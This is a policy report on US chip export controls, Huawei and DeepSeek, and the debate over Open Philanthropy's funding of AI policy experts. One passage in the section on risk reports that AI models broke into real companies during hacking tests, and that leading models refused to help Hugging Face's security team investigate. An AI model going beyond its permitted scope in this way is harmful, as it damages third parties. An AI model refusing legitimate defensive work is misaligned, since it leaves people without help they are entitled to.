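凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from a Chinese news site, gives DeepSeek's performance figures for the Ascend 950DT. Half of all answers begin within 277 milliseconds, and each then appears at about 138 tokens a second. A fully loaded chip takes in 929,600 tokens of input a second, but 97.2% of them repeat text the system has already processed and stored, such as the earlier part of a conversation. The chip does new work on only the remaining 2.8%:

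929,600 × 0.028 ≈ 26,000 tokens a second

The figures show that Huawei's chips can run a popular model well, but not what share of DeepSeek's traffic those chips carry. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026.

Training on Huawei's chips has been harder. SemiAnalysis reported earlier that this had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware. The food delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

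Analysts disagree about Huawei's software. Epoch AI considers it far less mature than Nvidia's, but Shan and Patel call Huawei's ecosystem well developed in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026). They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Even if they are right, Huawei would still have to make enough chips for the rest of the country.

### Did the controls help Huawei and hurt Nvidia?

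Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips and cost American firms sales. DeepSeek's work with Huawei supports the first claim. According to Shan and Patel, Huawei had no leading AI developer to prove its chips, and DeepSeek couldn't buy the compute it needed. If DeepSeek had been free to buy from Nvidia, it would have had less reason to write software for Huawei.

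Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out that China was developing its own chips years before the AI boom, so the controls did not start this effort, though they may have sped it up. They also slowed it by keeping the best lithography machines out of China. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home.

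The lost sales are large. In 2025 three Chinese firms had placed orders for over 1.3 million Nvidia H20 chips, worth more than $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) summarises the Trump administration's argument that selling the more powerful H200 will raise American chipmakers' market share while keeping the US lead in hardware.

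Defenders of the controls reply that such sales would add to China's compute. Huawei can't meet demand, so an H200 sold to a Chinese company probably doesn't replace a Huawei chip. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The roughly 880,000 H200s and comparable chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 would match Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for the whole year.

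This reply is convincing as long as Huawei is short of memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. As Huawei becomes able to make more chips, it will gain more from winning Nvidia's former customers.

### Who produced the estimates?

Epoch AI, the source of the Horinger and Huawei figures, has received grants from Open Philanthropy. The $204 million total for the main research groups excludes these grants. CNAS, RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology also receive philanthropic funding. The institute's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of compute. All these groups could share assumptions about how much compute matters.

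Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips is close to the number Huawei itself expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. CFR and CSIS, which are not among the main funded groups, also describe the controls as a real constraint.

Companies have their own interests. Anthropic's *2028* calls the controls "incredibly successful" and argues for tightening them, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia wants to sell more chips, and DeepSeek's performance figures advertise its engineering.

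### Why nobody can isolate the effect

The controls applied to all Chinese AI developers at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. American developers are a poor substitute because they have more money. The rules also changed almost every year, and some companies evaded them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China, over five times the capacity of the four Horinger buildings. A study of Chinese AI since 2022 would therefore measure the effect of controls that were partly evaded, rather than the effect they would have had if they had worked as written.

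The data are also incomplete. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Installing chips and training a model on them takes months, so November's restrictions on renting chips abroad can't have had much effect on Chinese models yet. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares how looser and stricter controls might affect the United States in the future, but it can't show what past controls achieved.

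### A slowdown is not the same as less risk

Even a proven delay would reduce risk only if someone used the time well. Parrack argues that the United States can slow its own development without losing its main advantage, which is compute rather than a few months of research. Anthropic expects that a large lead would help it and others engage Chinese experts on safety.

Some of the danger comes from the leading AI companies themselves, and limiting China's supply of chips would not prevent it. According to Cain, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into real companies during tests of their hacking ability.

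The controls may have increased some risks. If the chip shortage led Chinese developers to make models that need less compute, and they released those models openly, more people can now run a capable model without supervision. But open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, was one of the companies OpenAI's models broke into. When its security team tried to investigate, leading American models refused to help, so the team used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines.

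## What have Congress and the press said about the funder's influence, and does the evidence support it?

Since 2023, journalists and members of Congress have accused Open Philanthropy of placing sympathetic people in government, hiding its role and favouring AI companies in which its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had an interest. Many of the facts they cite are accurate. Open Philanthropy funded people who worked on AI and chip policy, and Moskovitz owned a large stake in Anthropic at the time. But none of the published articles and letters shows that anyone broke the law or that the stake shaped a policy. The critics have a stronger case when they object that one donor supports so many of the experts on a single subject.

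### Politico and the Horizon fellows

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. The three senators leading Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers, had one who came straight from OpenAI.

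Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared the network would distract lawmakers from the bias and misinformation that existing systems produce. She also thought licences would protect the leading companies from competition.

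Bordelon found several ties between Open Philanthropy and both OpenAI and Anthropic. The funder gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after OpenAI's Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once roomed with its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

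Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not screen applicants for their views on AI risk. But in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Even without screening, that invitation would probably attract more people who agreed with the funder.

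The offices that answered Bordelon said senators or senior staff made the decisions. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan.

### Letters from Congress in 2023 and 2024

In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about its planned awards for AI safety research and its dealings with RAND. According to a WIRED article reposted by AIPressRoom, they argued that experts disagreed about how to measure or even define AI safety. NIST said it would "respond through the appropriate channels". On 19 December, it asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for testing AI models, but WIRED could not determine whether the letter had prompted the request.

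In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies (*Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). In his letter to the National Science Foundation, he asked who was working there on loan from outside organisations (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). His evidence against Moskovitz came from press reports, including Bordelon's. He also named Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had reportedly funded staff in the White House science office.

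Cruz identified a real gap in disclosure, since agencies do not have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office. But in concluding that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from inside the administration, he treated an investor in one such company as the company itself. He also did not name anyone at the foundation whose salary Moskovitz paid.

Cruz's September 2024 Senate Commerce Committee letter to RAND had more evidence behind it, because RAND had already acknowledged helping with Biden's executive order. The letter also lists personal ties. Jason Matheny had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and sat on Horizon's board. Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time for RAND, had been on OpenAI's board until November 2023. But Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", when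 most of its money came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

Cruz spent much of the letter on a different issue, accusing RAND of helping the Biden administration to censor social media. He cited research contracts from the Department of Homeland Security, which were funded by taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy.

RAND had told Bordelon a year earlier that it had strict rules against funder influence and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". RAND does not appear to have published a reply to Cruz, who was in the minority and could not compel one on his own. President Trump revoked the executive order four months later.

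In November 2024 Cruz wrote to the Justice Department to ask whether GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, organisation or person to disclose it. Cruz pointed out that GovAI was based in Britain, had commented on US policy and was hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. He cited GovAI's annual report as evidence that its staff had lobbied in Washington.

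The law exempts purely academic work, but Cruz argued that any political activity removes the exemption. He was requesting records, and his letter does not by itself show that GovAI broke the law. He did not mention Open Philanthropy, the American donor that supplied about nine-tenths of GovAI's documented grants. That American funding makes GovAI a poor example of foreign money in American politics, but it doesn't settle the legal question, which also depends on whom GovAI's staff act for.

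### The Washington Examiner's reports

In 2025, the Washington Examiner connected Horizon directly to chip policy in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's profiles described one fellow "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researching them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government.

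The newspaper also found that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon replied that it took no policy positions and that host offices directed its fellows' work. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner cited Ben Buchanan's secondment from CSET to the White House and added that CSET's main donor had invested in Anthropic, which supported the kind of chip controls Buchanan had helped design. Shortly after Trump took office in 2025, Anthropic urged the new administration to keep those controls. That is evidence that the company supported the policy in 2025, but not that it helped make it in 2022.

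Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made a similar accusation in the same newspaper that September, this time about organisations that warn of harm from AI.

### The 2026 letters and the attacks on effective altruism

In the summer of 2026, members of Congress sent the Justice Department two letters about foreign influence on American AI. In the first, Senator Tom Cotton, who had introduced the Chip Security Act, asked for an investigation of campaigns against data centres (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). His main target was a network of non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai. In July, Representative Lance Gooden and five colleagues made a broader request (Representative Gooden's office, 2026).

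| Letter | Main request | Names the funder or Moskovitz? | Names a main research group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz to the National Science Foundation, July 2024 | Names and duties of staff on loan and of new AI staff, by 15 July | Moskovitz | No |
| Cruz to RAND, September 2024 | RAND's role in the executive order, the staff involved and its federal awards, by 27 September | Open Philanthropy | RAND |
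| Cruz to the Justice Department, November 2024 | GovAI's registration and its contacts with the department, by 12 December | No | GovAI |
| Cotton to the Justice Department, June 2026 | An investigation of foreign campaigns against data centres | No | No |
| Gooden and others to the Justice Department, July 2026 | An investigation of foreign-linked groups and undisclosed funding | No | No |

Neither 2026 letter is therefore evidence against the funder. Gooden asked whether organisations that lobby on export controls should register as foreign agents, a group that could in principle include GovAI. But he was worried about Chinese and Russian state media opposing American export controls, whereas CNAS and IAPS have spent years proposing ways to enforce them.

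Gooden cited a Fox News report that the Justice Department had begun a grand jury investigation of Singham's funding. The investigation had no stated connection to Open Philanthropy or the groups it funded.

In September 2026, the administration attacked effective altruism, the movement the funder is associated with. Its followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many worry about AI. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission, and Under Secretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous".

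These officials were making political arguments, and they alleged nothing about a grant in the remarks Forlini quotes. Altman and Amodei had just issued warnings about AI, and Trump had rejected an international slowdown. Forlini argues that opponents of regulation were attacking the movement to discredit wider public concern before it led to laws. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a related campaign to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

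It is not clear that the attacks worked. A Politico poll that Forlini cites found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Less than three months later, Republican leaders in Congress agreed to attach the three chip bills to the defence bill.

### Did the funder hide its money?

The funding has mostly been disclosed. In his footnotes, Cruz cites Open Philanthropy's own grant pages for the $16 million it gave RAND. CSET calls Open Philanthropy its main funder, and CNAS publishes a list of donors. The Good Ventures Foundation's annual tax filing, the *Return of Private Foundation*, is open to public inspection. A reporter or congressional aide can find the largest grants by looking for them.

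Other connections are harder to see. Some grants are private, and RAND's study of model weights thanked unnamed "supporters". In 2023 Levine would not tell Bordelon how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the initial grant of about $3 million. The Examiner later reported that Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

The number of organisations involved also makes the money harder to trace. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving. A senator's aide might, for example, be a Horizon fellow whose salary came from Good Ventures on the advice of Open Philanthropy, and might rely on a CSET report funded by the same donors. Even if every grant were public, the senator might not know that the same donors had funded both the aide and the report.

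David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Bordelon that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Naming the original donor in each fellow's official biography would provide much of that disclosure with almost no effort.

### Did Moskovitz stand to profit?

Moskovitz held a stake in Anthropic from 2021 until early 2025, while funded groups worked on the 2022 chip controls and the 2023 executive order. Controls that hold back Chinese developers can make an American developer more valuable, so he had a financial interest in at least some of the policies. That interest can't explain the creation of CSET, which Open Philanthropy launched in January 2019, about two years before he invested. The timing doesn't rule it out as a motive for later grants to CSET, RAND and GovAI.

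The effect of compute thresholds on Anthropic is less obvious. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, replied that limits on who may do risky AI work would favour the companies already in the lead. Both can be right, because a start-up is exempt while its models remain under the threshold, but if it tries to catch up, it must meet the same requirements as Anthropic with less money.

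The size of the advantage depends on what the law requires. Biden's order required reports, which cost little for any company able to train such a large model. A licensing requirement could delay a competitor for months or stop it altogether. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly opposed licences in June 2023 because they looked like "picking winners". This weakens the theory that funded experts who supported licences were serving Anthropic.

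Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved the stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling the shares. The Examiner valued the stake at roughly $500 million. By the time Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, it was worth billions.

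On that day Moskovitz said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". An investor interested only in the share price would have had no reason to say this. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) also describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Critics who treat Anthropic, the funder and the research groups as a single interest have to explain why those parties now disagree in public.

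### Why the transfer did not end the exposure

Moving the shares removed Moskovitz's and Tuna's personal profit, but the non-profit that received them still gains or loses with Anthropic. Suppose it holds $4 billion of the company's shares and gives away 5% of their value each year:

0.05 × $4 billion = $200 million

If a new law halved the share price, the annual grants would fall too:

0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million

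Moskovitz and Tuna would be no poorer, but the non-profit would have $100 million a year less for its causes. Someone who sincerely wanted to spend that money on malaria vaccines could still hesitate to support the law. This conflict between two charitable aims would be less troubling than one involving private gain, but it could still affect decisions about which AI research to fund.

The non-profit could end this exposure by selling the shares and investing in something unrelated to AI. Levine declined to name the non-profit, so outsiders can't check whether it has done this or whether it pays for AI policy research. This is now the most important gap in the funder's disclosure, especially since the stake is worth several times what it was when it was transferred.

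Coefficient Giving could also depend on Anthropic without owning any shares. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two main organisations likely to handle the new AI fortunes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price set for the company's stock market listing. If 1% of that went through Coefficient Giving, that would be $1.12 billion, more than five times the $204 million in grants to the main research groups and smaller projects.

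Those donors could influence grants without making demands, because staff who expect a large gift may avoid offending the people who might give it. For example, staff might decide against a grant to study whether Anthropic's security is good enough. There is no evidence that this has happened.

A fall in Anthropic's value could also hurt the groups that depend on such gifts. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* mentions the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, after which charities had to return grants from its Future Fund. Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately, so a crash shouldn't force charities to return past gifts, but it would reduce future ones.

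### Did one viewpoint crowd out others?

Venkatasubramanian argued that Congress gives so little attention to technology that it may pass only one major AI law. If funded experts persuade it to focus that law on human extinction, problems such as discrimination will have to wait. This is a reasonable concern, but in 2023 the evidence for it was mainly the critics' own impressions. A better test would be to count the witnesses at congressional AI hearings who had the funder's support and check what they asked for.

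Biden's order is some evidence against the charge, because the compute threshold was a small part of it. By Cruz's count, the order directed agencies to take more than 100 actions across many areas of policy. Funded groups also disagree with one another, as CNAS's two 2025 reports on chips show. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows doubted both export controls and effective altruism.

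One defence of the funder is that donors often support people who already agree with them. That answers the accusation that it bought opinions, but not the accusation that it crowded out other views. For example, five of ten equally able researchers might worry about catastrophes and the other five about discrimination. If a donor pays the first five to work full-time in Washington for three years while the others advise Congress between university classes, Congress will hear far more from the first group, even though nobody has changed their mind.

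The charge is most convincing within the small field of compute governance. The funder supplied most of CSET's money and nearly all of GovAI's known grants, and the best-known smuggling estimates share authors and assumptions. Experts who think compute is the wrong thing to regulate have fewer places to find paid work. In Congress as a whole, however, the funder's favoured ideas faced strong competition. The GAIN AI Act failed in 2025 even though Banks's office had hosted a Horizon fellow.

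### Did outsiders improperly write policy?

RAND helped write Biden's order by supplying drafts. Matheny also told a RAND meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner. He was probably referring to that month's revision of the chip rules. His statement is evidence of the second grade that officials used the research, though he had reason to emphasise RAND's influence to his own staff.

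The most awkward document for RAND is an email that Jeff Alstott sent in April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND. He attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the plan and his name "off the public internet" and said it was not a RAND report. RAND explained that the plan was not yet final.

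Privately sharing a draft with staff from both parties is common in Washington, but a reader of RAND's published work would not have known that one of its senior scientists was promoting this plan. Congress did not enact the plan, and the executive order did not require licences.

No public finding contradicts Buchanan's statement that he followed every ethics rule. According to Bordelon, the law that let the White House borrow him also lets non-profits pay the salaries of congressional fellows. Stretton objects to what the rules permit. He thinks fellows should avoid subjects in which their backers have an interest, but a strict version of that rule would exclude many of the people with relevant knowledge. Zwetsloot would prefer that the government employ enough experts of its own, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower it.

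### How much have chip companies spent?

Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million against the GAIN AI Act, and chip companies also gave money to CNAS. Advocates of AI safeguards have political money too. In July 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a gift from Amodei to a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. A day later, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a larger campaign to win over Republicans.

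| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, according to Banks | $5 million | Defeating one bill in 2025 |
| Nvidia, Qualcomm, Intel and the Semiconductor Industry Association | At least $350,000 in a year | Gifts to CNAS |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | About $43 million from 2019 to 2025 | Estimated spending on compute and AI security research |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | About $14.7 million | Reported support for Horizon |
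| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Election spending by a group that favours AI regulation |
| Public First Action | $15 million | Winning Republican support for AI safeguards |

The $43 million estimate is about $6 million a year, only slightly more than Nvidia reportedly spent opposing a single bill. Nvidia's lobbyists could ask a member of Congress to remove a particular provision, whereas the funder's money went mainly to research and training, because US tax law penalises private foundations for paying for lobbying. Research and training may take years to affect a law and may never do so.

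Nvidia's spending was also much more clearly connected to its profits, since the bill would have restricted its sales. Its lobbying succeeded in 2025 but had not stopped the three chip bills by early December 2026. The figures suggest that the funder faced an industry with money and influence of its own. But the funder's side was not always short of money, since Public First Action's campaign alone cost three times what Banks says Nvidia spent.
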